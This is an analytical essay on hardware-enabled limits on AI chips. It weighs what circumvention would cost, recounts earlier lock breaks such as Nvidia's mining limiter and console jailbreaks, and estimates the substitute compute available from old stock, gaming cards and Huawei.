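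This trade shows that technicians can open, test and rebuild expensive boards without the manufacturer's help, and that customers will pay them to do it. It does not show that they can defeat a security check, because replacing a failed memory chip is very different from editing a circuit inside the processor, and a rebuilt board still needs firmware that the processor will accept. The technicians' skills threaten limits that depend on a separate component on the board, or on an enclosure around it, more than limits that depend on security blocks spread throughout the processor.

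Altering the hardware takes capacity as well as skill. Copying a file to 100,000 chips, the number in a large frontier cluster, might take an afternoon, but a workshop that altered 500 chips a month would need almost 17 years. Twelve such workshops would need about 17 months. A determined government could train more technicians, but that would take time and be difficult to hide.

### When an attack pays

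Proponents answer that a lock need not be unbreakable if breaking it on a useful scale costs more than it is worth. Petrie makes a related point when he gives priority to stopping attacks that somebody could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. Let F be the cost of developing the attack, c the cost of applying it to one chip, v the value of a freed chip to the attacker, and N the number of chips. The attack pays if:

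F + N × c < N × v

If v is greater than c, the attacker breaks even at N = F ÷ (v − c). Suppose developing the attack costs $20 million (F) and a freed chip is worth $30,000 (v). To show the effect of each cost, the table applies these illustrative figures to the 2,400 chips that the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case ordered and to a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips.

| Cost per chip (c) | Break-even number | Gain or loss on 2,400 chips | Gain or loss on 100,000 chips |
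|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | About 680 | $50.8 million gain | $2.93 billion gain |
| $2,800 | About 740 | $45.3 million gain | $2.7 billion gain |
| $25,000 | 4,000 | $8 million loss | $480 million gain |
| $35,000 | Never | $32 million loss | $520 million loss |

The $2,800 row uses the higher repair price from China. If removing a limit were no harder than such a repair, the lock would offer little protection against a large smuggler.

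The development cost, F, matters much less than the cost per chip, c, because the attacker pays F once but pays c for every chip. Doubling F to $40 million at c = $500 would raise the break-even number from about 680 chips to about 1,360, which is still far fewer than a frontier cluster contains. Doubling it again would matter little to an attacker who planned to unlock 100,000 chips. A lock that takes a brilliant team two years to break may therefore still be a poor one if the team's method then works on every chip in minutes.

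It also explains why a chip would have thousands of security blocks. They might make the first attack more expensive, but their main value would be forcing the attacker to repeat difficult work on each chip. Giving every chip a different secret has a similar purpose, because extracting one secret does not unlock the next chip. Nobody has yet built an AI chip with these blocks, so nobody knows whether they would raise c to $500 or $50,000.

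A purely software attack is the worst case for proponents because it brings c close to zero. With F at $20 million and v at $30,000, the first attacker breaks even at about 670 chips. After that, the attacker can sell the software or give it away. For the next user, F is also close to zero, so the attack is profitable even on a single chip. Instructions for a physical attack can spread too, but everyone who follows them still has to buy equipment and use skilled labour on each chip.

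The manufacturer may be able to patch the flaw that a software attack exploits. A regulator could then refuse new licences until owners installed the patch, which would protect chips that were still locked, but smuggled chips that an attacker had already unlocked would keep working. A physical attack takes longer to spread, but the manufacturer cannot fix the weakness in chips it has already sold.

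The value of a freed chip is harder to estimate than the table suggests. An owner whose licence has expired has already paid for the chip, so v may be close to the full value of using it, but a smuggler still has to buy one. If a locked chip costs $20,000 and would be worth $30,000 unlocked, the smuggler's v is only $10,000, and the break-even number at c = $500 rises to about 2,100. Cheap substitutes also reduce v, because an attacker won't pay more to free a chip than the same computation would cost elsewhere.

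A government may value the chip at much more than its market price. If a state that could not get enough computation any other way valued each chip at $100,000, removing the limit would pay off after about 310 chips, even at a cost of $35,000 per chip. The word "never" in the table therefore applies only to an attacker who values the chip at its market price. For a state, a high cost per chip mainly adds expense and delay. Removing the limit from 100,000 chips would cost $2.52 billion at $25,000 each, compared with $70 million at $500 each. The larger sum might not stop a great power, but it would leave less money for other uses, including building its own chips.

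The case against a limit is strong if the likely attack is easy to copy from one chip to another, which is a serious possibility for an offline licence that exists only in firmware. It is weaker if removing the limit takes hours of delicate work on every processor. Critics usually make the broader objection that somebody will eventually unlock a chip. That is very likely true, but it is little evidence about whether a limit is useful.

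### Inspection, self-destruction and testing

Proponents also suggest three other defenses: exposing attacks, designing the chip so that an attack destroys it, and finding ways to attack the lock before anyone relies on it.

Like Ansari, CNAS thinks that tamper evidence, a lasting mark left by any attempt to alter the chip, may be enough where inspectors can visit, and is a feasible step before full tamper-proofing. Tamper evidence also helps to counter the economics of large attacks, because a profitable attack will involve many chips, which makes it easier to detect by sampling. If an owner had altered 4,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, a random sample of 74 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If the owner had altered only 680, the inspector would need to examine about 440 for the same chance.

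These odds depend on the inspector having a complete list of the chips and recognising an altered one. For this reason, CNAS wants a way to track who owns data-centre chips. Inspectors would not see smuggled chips, and a software attack might leave no physical mark. Inspection is therefore a good reply to the objection when a treaty gives inspectors access or the owner is a domestic company. It does very little to enforce export controls in a country that refuses inspectors.

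If inspectors do have access, they may not need to trust the chip's internal protections. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using guards, access controls and inspections to check that monitoring devices are in place and correctly wired, without examining the silicon in depth. The system would work with existing AI hardware and could, in principle, use off-the-shelf components. Confidential data would not leave the facility, even in encrypted form. This approach avoids many of the attacks described above, but it works only if the owner consents to supervision, and a smuggler will not.

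Where inspectors cannot visit, flexHEG's self-destruct fuses could strongly deter tampering even if they sometimes failed. If a smuggler pays $20,000 for each locked chip and destroys half of them trying to remove the lock, each unlocked chip costs $40,000 on average. The smuggler would lose money selling unlocked chips for $30,000, even if the alteration itself cost nothing.

Honest owners would risk losing chips to false alarms. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, an operator with 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year, in addition to having its work interrupted. Ordinary repairs could also trigger the fuses. Designers would have to make the sensors sensitive enough to catch a skilled attacker but tolerant of heat, vibration and maintenance, and they have not yet done this for an AI chip. *can hardware save us from software*, a post on the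 forum LessWrong, reported that flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. It also said that the devices were not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG projects were active when the post was published.

Red-teaming, in which defenders invite skilled people to attack their system, could show whether any of these protections work. Petrie wants researchers independent of the chipmakers to do it, because the chipmakers may prioritize keeping costs down and avoiding disruption for customers. CNAS recommends that the US government offer rewards for finding flaws, starting with a public prize for defeating security features on today's AI chips. CNAS would then have the Commerce Department allow exports to more difficult destinations as the features proved effective.

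Such tests could replace the invented figures in the break-even calculation with measured ones, and pending US legislation would also require an estimate of what circumvention would cost. If a team broke the lock for $2 million, that would prove that F was no higher than $2 million, but a team's failure would not prove that a state with a hundred times its budget would also fail. The tests would be most useful for finding cheap software attacks while the manufacturer could still fix the flaws or cancel the design.

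Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, has urged proponents to be clear about what hardware adds to software. His 2024 essay *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cautions against assuming that a control is secure because it is in the hardware. With the firmware licence, for example, the hardware checks the firmware's signature, but the licence check is still a program, and a mistake in it could be as easy to exploit as a mistake in any other program.

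Domestic regulators need such a licence least, because cloud companies already suspend accounts and restrict customers' access to AI chips, as Ansari notes. A limit inside the chip is more useful in a country where no court order applies, but an owner there can also try to remove it without being interrupted.

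## Earlier locks that users and open-source programmers undid

No chipmaker yet sells an AI chip that stops when a regulator's licence runs out, so nobody has had the chance to unlock one. Critics who expect enthusiasts to break any such limit point to earlier locks that people broke on cheaper hardware. The closest case is a limit that Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021. Nvidia lifted it by accident within three weeks. Outside programmers defeated it on most cards in a little over 14 months, though the locks on some games consoles held up far better.

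### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, called miners, to do repetitive calculations that graphics cards perform quickly. Miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded on 18 February by announcing a limit on the RTX 3060, a gaming card due on sale a week later (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card's driver, the software that lets a computer operate it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia would sell professional miners a separate line of cards with no display outputs.

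Nvidia had commercial reasons to want the limit to hold. The mining cards sold for higher prices, according to Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Keeping gaming cards out of mines would also prevent a glut of second-hand cards when the boom ended, like the one that had hurt the market in 2018.

Nvidia told the magazine PC Gamer, "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver" (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another, so a miner could not simply substitute altered software.

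Nvidia then released a driver that undid the lock itself. The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and by 16 March two technology sites had found that a new driver for developers, version 470.05, let it mine at full speed. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The withdrawal did little good, because people already had copies to share, the driver had no expiry date, and the card accepted it on the strength of Nvidia's genuine signature.

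The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of Nvidia's other checks still worked. But Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day, enough to repay its $329 list price in about 66 days. At half that profit, repayment would have taken more than four months. Petrie warns of the same problem with licensing firmware, where a release can be flawed but validly signed.

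In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping revised RTX 3060s and extended the limit to newly made versions of three other cards. Their firmware blocked earlier drivers that lacked the limit, much like the rollback protection on an AI chip. Nvidia's partners labelled the three added models "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on the box and in shop listings. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change did not apply to cards customers already owned. Nvidia left the $1,500 RTX 3090 unrestricted because its price made it less attractive to miners.

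Programmers outside Nvidia then partly undid the limit. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that a new version of NBMiner, a popular mining program, had raised restricted cards from 50 per cent of their full mining speed to between 68 and 70 per cent. The program worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on both Windows and Linux, according to Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, so miners did not have to find an old one. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30 per cent of the card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time, which was possible because the limit slowed only Ethereum and a few similar currencies.

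On 23 February 2022, Nvidia learned that intruders had broken into its network and stolen employee credentials and proprietary information. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have source code for the limiter and offered to sell a program that bypassed it, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the limit and make its drivers open-source, and said it was acting for gamers and miners. Nvidia refused to remove the limit, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reported.

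The first full bypass appeared ten weeks later. The mining software company NiceHash announced it on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Neither The Block nor Tom's Hardware connected it with the stolen code. In tests for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the bypass raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million mining calculations a second to between 108 and 110 million. It did not yet work on two newer models with a third version of the limiter. On 19 May, NiceHash released software that recovered 90 per cent of those models' performance, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

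Nvidia removed the limit in driver 522.25 in October 2022, without mentioning it in the release notes. The limit had little purpose by then, because Ethereum had stopped using miners on 15 September. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) called the removal an attempt to clear old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found that implausible, because mining was no longer profitable even at full speed. PC Gamer's view seems more convincing.

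The limit did reduce mining output for a time. Ethereum mining continued for 567 days after the RTX 3060 went on sale. A miner who adopted each outside bypass on the day it appeared would have lost half the card's output for the first 171 days, 30 per cent for the next 265, and nothing for the last 131, an average loss of about 29 per cent. This estimate ignores the driver released by mistake and the trick of mining two currencies. It is much harder to say whether more cards reached gamers as a result, because the price of Ethereum and the supply of chips were changing at the same time.

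### Functions restored on consumer cards

On its gaming cards, Nvidia has also switched off functions that it sells to businesses at a higher price. One is virtualisation, which lets several users share a graphics card as though each had their own. Nvidia supported it only on certain data-centre and professional models. Some gaming cards contain the same chip as those models, so the restriction was only in software, as the first notes for *vgpu_unlock* pointed out in January 2021.

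Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock* credits the tool to Jonathan Johansson, and other programmers have since produced faster versions. The tool could save a user thousands of dollars on a professional card, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* judged it useless to most people because it worked only on Linux and with one kind of virtualisation software. It covers cards dating back to 2014, so the restriction had lasted more than six years on the oldest of them, probably more because few people wanted to remove it than because it was well protected.

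Direct transfer between cards matters more for AI. It lets two cards in one computer exchange data without the usual detour through the main processor and its memory. People who bought pairs of RTX 4090s, which Nvidia released in October 2022, found that direct transfer did not work. By April 2024 tinygrad, an open-source AI software project, had published a modified driver that enabled it. A contributor to *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, reported switching to that driver.

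The motive was probably commercial. The company behind tinygrad sells the TinyBox, a $15,000 computer built from gaming cards because they are cheaper than business ones, and TechPowerUp reported that the company was considering a model with six RTX 4090s. A programmer known as aikitoria later maintained another version of the driver. *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026) describes using that version to run a language model faster on two older RTX 3090s at home.

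That author reported a gain of 10 to 30 per cent, but had also tuned the software for the cards, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to direct transfer. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a test intended to change only the transfer method, found an average gain of 2.7 per cent in a single run. Evidently, people will work to remove a lock even when they gain very little by doing so.

Nvidia had made this work easier. In May 2022 it published the source code of the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the operating system, starting with data-centre cards, as it explained when it later moved fully to the open version. Anyone can edit that code, so a restriction in the driver does almost nothing to stop a programmer. But the open driver works with the same firmware on the card as the closed one, so the signature still protects a restriction in signed firmware.

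### Consoles and phones

Games consoles are in some ways a closer technical match for a licensed AI chip. The maker expects the owner to attack the machine, usually to play copied games, and designs the hardware to resist.

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. Its protection held until August 2010, when a small plug-in device went on sale that let owners run copied games. That December, a group of hobbyists called fail0verflow told a conference in Berlin that Sony had made an elementary mistake in generating its digital signatures that let outsiders calculate its private key. The group argued that the protection had lasted so long partly because Sony had originally let owners install Linux, which gave skilled hobbyists little reason to attack it. Sony withdrew that option in April 2010. George Hotz, who published a PlayStation 3 signing key in January 2011, later founded the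 company behind tinygrad.

Nintendo's Switch console went on sale in March 2017 with a processor made by Nvidia. In April 2018, two groups published a flaw in the processor's start-up code that let owners bypass the console's lock. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles, because the code was permanent. The attack required physical access to the console, and owners had to repeat it after each restart.

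Hobbyists removed Apple's software restrictions from the first iPhone within weeks of its release in June 2007. For years, Apple issued updates to close the holes that made this possible, while others found new ones. In September 2019, a researcher using the name axi0mX published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones sold from 2011 onwards. The public had not known about the flaw for almost eight years, and Apple could not fix it in phones already sold.

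Microsoft's Xbox One is the strongest counter-example. It went on sale in November 2013, and in its first ten years nobody published a way to play copied games on it. In 2024 a hobbyist published a flaw that gave control of the part of the system that runs apps, but not the part that runs games. Microsoft had designed the console to withstand an owner with tools and physical access. From 2016 Microsoft also let owners run their own programs for a small fee, which removed one of the motives that fail0verflow had described.

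| Lock | Introduced | Time until broken | Who broke it | How the fix spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia mining limit, first version | February 2021 | 19 days | Nvidia, by mistake | Download |
| Nvidia mining limit, most restricted cards | February to May 2021 | Under 6 months in part, just over 14 months in full | NBMiner, then NiceHash | Download |
| Nvidia mining limit, third version | January 2022 | About 4 months, to 90 per cent of full speed | NiceHash | Download |
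| Virtualisation on gaming cards | 2014 for the oldest cards covered | More than 6 years | Jonathan Johansson | Download |
| Direct transfer on the RTX 4090 | October 2022 | About 18 months | tinygrad | Download |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 3 years 9 months | Sellers of a plug-in device, then fail0verflow | A device for each console, later also by download |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Under 14 months | Two groups of hobbyists | Download, plus physical access at every restart |
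| iPhone start-up code | October 2011 | Almost 8 years | axi0mX | Download, plus a cable to each phone at every restart |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | More than 10 years | A hobbyist, in part | Download, for the part that runs apps |

The times run from the first sale of the product to the first public break and don't measure how long anyone worked on breaking it.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

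Critics are right that people with almost no skill can use a bypass that took unusual skill to find. The Block reported that part of NiceHash's website went down the day after its announcement, possibly because so many miners were visiting it. Demand for a bypass also put some users at risk, since an earlier "unlocker" for the same cards turned out to be malware.

The mining limit is particularly strong evidence against a cap that depends on recognising a forbidden kind of work. Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, which Smith thought made it easy to tell apart from games and other computing, yet people still got around Nvidia's limit. Telling a dangerous training run from a harmless one would be much harder.

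The evidence is weaker against an offline licence, which stops all work, whatever it is. Nvidia's limit also never expired, so a miner with a working bypass could use the bypass for as long as mining paid. The mistaken driver release of March 2021 would have done less harm if the chips had still needed a new licence every few weeks, but just as much if the mistake had been in the licence check itself.

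Programmers got round the limit on the Nvidia cards by changing the driver or writing mining software that avoided it, and in March 2021 Nvidia itself signed the faulty driver. None of the reports on the cards describes anyone defeating the signature check on the firmware, and proponents can fairly reply that these cases show little about how well signed firmware would hold. But attackers can target weaker parts, so the designers of a licence would have to protect those too.

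Price affects how many people try to undo a lock. Anyone who could find an RTX 3060 for $329 could buy one and post what they learned. Data-centre chips cost far more, and a customer who rents one from a cloud company does not control its firmware. Operators of large data centres also rely on Nvidia for updates, replacement parts and technical help, and Nvidia could refuse these to a customer who tampered with its chips. A legitimate cloud company therefore has far more to lose from tampering than a miner did, but a smuggler already does without most of that support.

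A few operators own most AI chips, which makes the chips easier to inspect, but also means that a software bypass would not have to reach thousands of separate users. One operator could install it on 100,000 chips in the same building. Having to modify each chip physically would probably slow that operator down, but downloadable software defeated every Nvidia lock in the table.

The record contains little about states. Apart from Nvidia, those who broke these locks wanted to make money, save money, run their own software or win recognition, and most had good reason to publish. An intelligence agency that unlocked an AI chip would keep quiet, because publicity would help the manufacturer fix the flaw. Failed attempts and locks that nobody bothered to attack also rarely make the news. The table therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a given lock is to fail, and a long period without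 reports of a broken lock on an AI chip would be weak evidence that nobody had broken it.

Even a lock that is eventually broken may cause a useful delay. If a lock on AI chips lasted as long as the one on Nvidia's gaming cards, about 14 months, and the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, those runs would be about five times as large by the time the lock was broken. A smuggled cluster that could have matched the frontier at the start would then have about a fifth of the computing power it needed to keep up. That delay has some value for a regulator who wants to slow a rival, but much less under a treaty that forbids training above a fixed size, because the unlocked cluster could still exceed the limit.

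The Xbox One is the main reason to expect a lock on AI chips to last longer than 14 months, but Microsoft had advantages that the designers of an AI chip would lack. It controlled the whole machine, and owners had already broken the protection on its first two consoles. An H100 with a licence added by firmware update would be more like the gaming cards, since Nvidia did not design it to resist an owner with a laboratory. A future chip with protection built in from the start might do as well as the Xbox One, but it would be the first of its kind, and its attackers might have government funding.

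## Using older, consumer, foreign or custom-built chips instead

An owner who cannot unlock a restricted chip may be able to do the same work on an unrestricted one. A limit on new data-centre chips does not affect chips that people already own. It may also leave out gaming cards, chips from China and chips that companies design for their own use.

Substitutes exist, but their computing power varies widely. A substitute too weak to keep up with the largest laboratories may still be good enough to train one dangerous model.

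### Chips sold before the limit

The most detailed public estimates of the installed base are in *AI Chip Sales*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They draw on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many of these operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

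Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because installation can take months.

Growth estimates depend on the period and on whose chips they include. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024, and that of all the major designers' chips 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its newest figure, published in *Data Insights* in November 2026, is 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI recorded a roughly sixfold surge in quarterly sales in 2023, and they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the base grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

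Suppose that from some date every new chip carries a limit, that the base grows by a factor g each year, and that nobody retires an old chip. After t years, the share of computing power without the limit is:

1 ÷ g^t

| Annual growth (g) | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (Nvidia, 2019 to 2024) | 43 per cent | 19 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 2.6 (all major designers, latest year) | 38 per cent | 15 per cent | 6 per cent |
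| 3.3 (all major designers, since 2022) | 30 per cent | 9 per cent | 3 per cent |

These figures support proponents if danger depends on relative computing power. Even if old chips remained available, a state that had only those chips would fall steadily behind its rivals, which could train much larger models and use them for defence.

The same calculation supports critics if danger depends on an absolute amount of computation, such as the amount needed to train a model that can help design a bioweapon. The old chips' share falls only because the total grows, and the chips can do as much as before. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model in 2026, chips that can supply it then can still supply it in 2029, when better algorithms may have reduced the amount needed.

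### The old stock in training runs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer models may well have taken more. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 160,000 H100s for that long. That is 0.8 per cent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

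The table shows how many such runs the unrestricted stock could support at once, depending on when the limit began.

| Start of the limit | Unrestricted stock (H100-equivalents) | Simultaneous 90-day runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 125 |
| End of 2026 | 52 million | 325 |
| Mid-2028 | 218 million | About 1,360 |

The last row assumes that development takes 18 months from the end of 2026, the shortest time in CNAS's estimate, and that the base keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. Growth may well slow. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and cannot keep multiplying without dramatic changes in the economy. Even so, delay is a serious problem for anyone worried about the absolute amount of uncontrolled computing power, because every chip sold in the meantime stays outside the limit.

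No single owner could use the whole stock. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and the American government can enforce rules on those companies without controls built into the chips. The remaining 29 per cent would still support 36 of the runs in the table, if its owners could combine the chips into large enough clusters.

The chips already in China are harder to dismiss, because a limit on new chips would not affect them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power and enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

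### How long old chips remain useful

A new chip design can displace older ones quickly once it is on sale. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supplied 3 per cent of the computing power of the company's AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its share was 49 per cent a year later and 77 per cent by the end of 2024. If the installed computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and every new chip carries the limit, restricted chips will provide more than half of it after about nine months.

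Published estimates of the delay are longer because they set a stricter standard. Ansari cites an estimate of four years for sufficiently widespread deployment once development is finished. If the base grows 2.6-fold a year, old chips would make up 2 per cent of it after four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2.7 to 3.9 years, which would leave old chips with a share of 8 per cent at the low end and 2 per cent at the high end.

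Hopper may be too optimistic a precedent, however. Customers wanted it because it was faster, whereas some would avoid a generation that carried a limit. They could also stockpile chips without the limit before the rule took effect. Chinese firms accumulated more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-speed memory before American export controls on it began in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026. A long public debate followed by a fixed start date would give AI chip buyers time to do the same.

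Proponents reply that old chips wear out. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about how many. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because new sales are so much larger, which is reasonable for calculating shares. Retirement matters much more if the concern is the absolute amount of old hardware, because nothing else reduces it unless an update can add the limit to existing chips. If owners retired a tenth of their remaining old chips each year, 59 per cent would still be working after five years.

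Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia claims that Rubin, its newest generation, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one. A cloud company that has to match its competitors' prices would therefore want to replace its old chips, but somebody who already owned old chips and wanted one dangerous model would have much less reason to care about the extra electricity.

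Power for such a run would cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. At that ratio, 160,000 H100-equivalents would need about 250 megawatts. Ninety days of electricity would cost about $43 million at an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, less than 1 per cent of the $4.8 billion that 160,000 chips would cost at $30,000 each.

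A more promising reply is to bring some old chips under the limit with a firmware licence. If the five largest owners could install one on all their chips, the unrestricted stock would fall by 71 per cent. But Petrie based his firmware design on the H100, and much of Google's and Amazon's computing power comes from their own custom chips, which might need a different design. Smuggled chips would also be the least likely to receive the update.

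### Consumer graphics cards

Epoch's totals cover only dedicated AI chips, so they exclude gaming cards. People buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year, although most are much weaker than the best ones.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 can perform about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second for AI training, compared with roughly 990 trillion for an H100, so six cards match one H100 on paper. Matching the 160,000 H100s in the example would take about 960,000 cards. At the original list price of $1,599 each, they would cost about $1.5 billion, less than a third of the price of the H100s.

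This comparison makes gaming cards look better than they are. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80, so a large model has to be spread over more cards. The cards then have to exchange more data through a slot that carries about 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 over the H100's links. Much of their computing power would go to waste in conventional training. At 450 watts each, the cards alone would also draw about 430 megawatts, nearly four times as much as the H100s.

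The objection is much stronger for smaller jobs. A few gaming cards can run many open-weight models or adapt one to a new purpose. Hobbyists have already restored the direct data transfer between cards that Nvidia left out of the RTX 4090, and Chinese workshops make the card more useful still by doubling its memory. A cap on data-centre chips therefore cannot stop someone from misusing a model that can already be downloaded.

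A regulator could extend the rule to the most powerful gaming cards. American export rules have covered the RTX 4090 since late 2023, so there is a precedent for treating some gaming cards like data-centre chips. But the more gaming cards the rule covers, the weaker the proponents' claim that it would affect only a tiny fraction of chips and hardly any ordinary people.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the American government cannot make it install a limit. In 2026 its chips are still much slower than Nvidia's, and it can make far fewer of them. The figures below are from Epoch AI, which assumed the price of the Huawei chip.

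| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated production in 2026 | 1.5 million chips | 5.9 million chips |
| Computing power of that production | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed on 4-bit arithmetic | 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second | 13.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
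| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The main constraint on production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Ascend production would need at most 20,000. But Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will contain Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on a foreign stockpile that should run out during the year.

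SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

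Epoch expects that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, if it had only Chinese-made HBM. Smuggling ten times that much memory would raise the share to only 11 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That appears to exaggerate an already large gap, since by Epoch's figures a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making in 2026.

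Huawei's output looks much less reassuring in absolute terms. Its 2026 production could in theory support five simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for 75 to 112 such runs.

Real performance is likely to be lower. Half of Huawei's chips for 2026 are a version designed for the first stage of answering a user's request, and its slower memory makes it a poor choice for most other work. Huawei's software is also immature. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek later adapted its V4 model to run on Ascend. Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of V4's training, but Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek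 Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Huawei did not specify which stage, and the later stages need much less computation.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of the cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at New Carlisle. If the Ascend chips trained models as efficiently as H100s, which they probably do not, Horinger could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. A government that badly wanted the result could accept the cost and the delay.

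### Whether limits help Huawei

Some critics argue that limits on American chips would help Huawei, because buyers who dislike the limits would switch to its chips and give it the income and experience it needs to improve.

There is some evidence that restrictions on American chips push Chinese buyers towards domestic ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of its market share, "In China, we have now dropped to zero", as Tom's Hardware reported, while Huawei was expecting $12 billion in revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI thinks that export controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, and that Chinese laboratories then find faults in the software, which helps Huawei fix them and design better chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Hugging Face hosts many of the world's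 open-weight models, so it is well placed to notice such a change.

But Huawei cannot quickly make more chips to meet higher demand while it is short of memory. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that this preference will last for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei could later use higher income to fund research and new factories, so the argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026.

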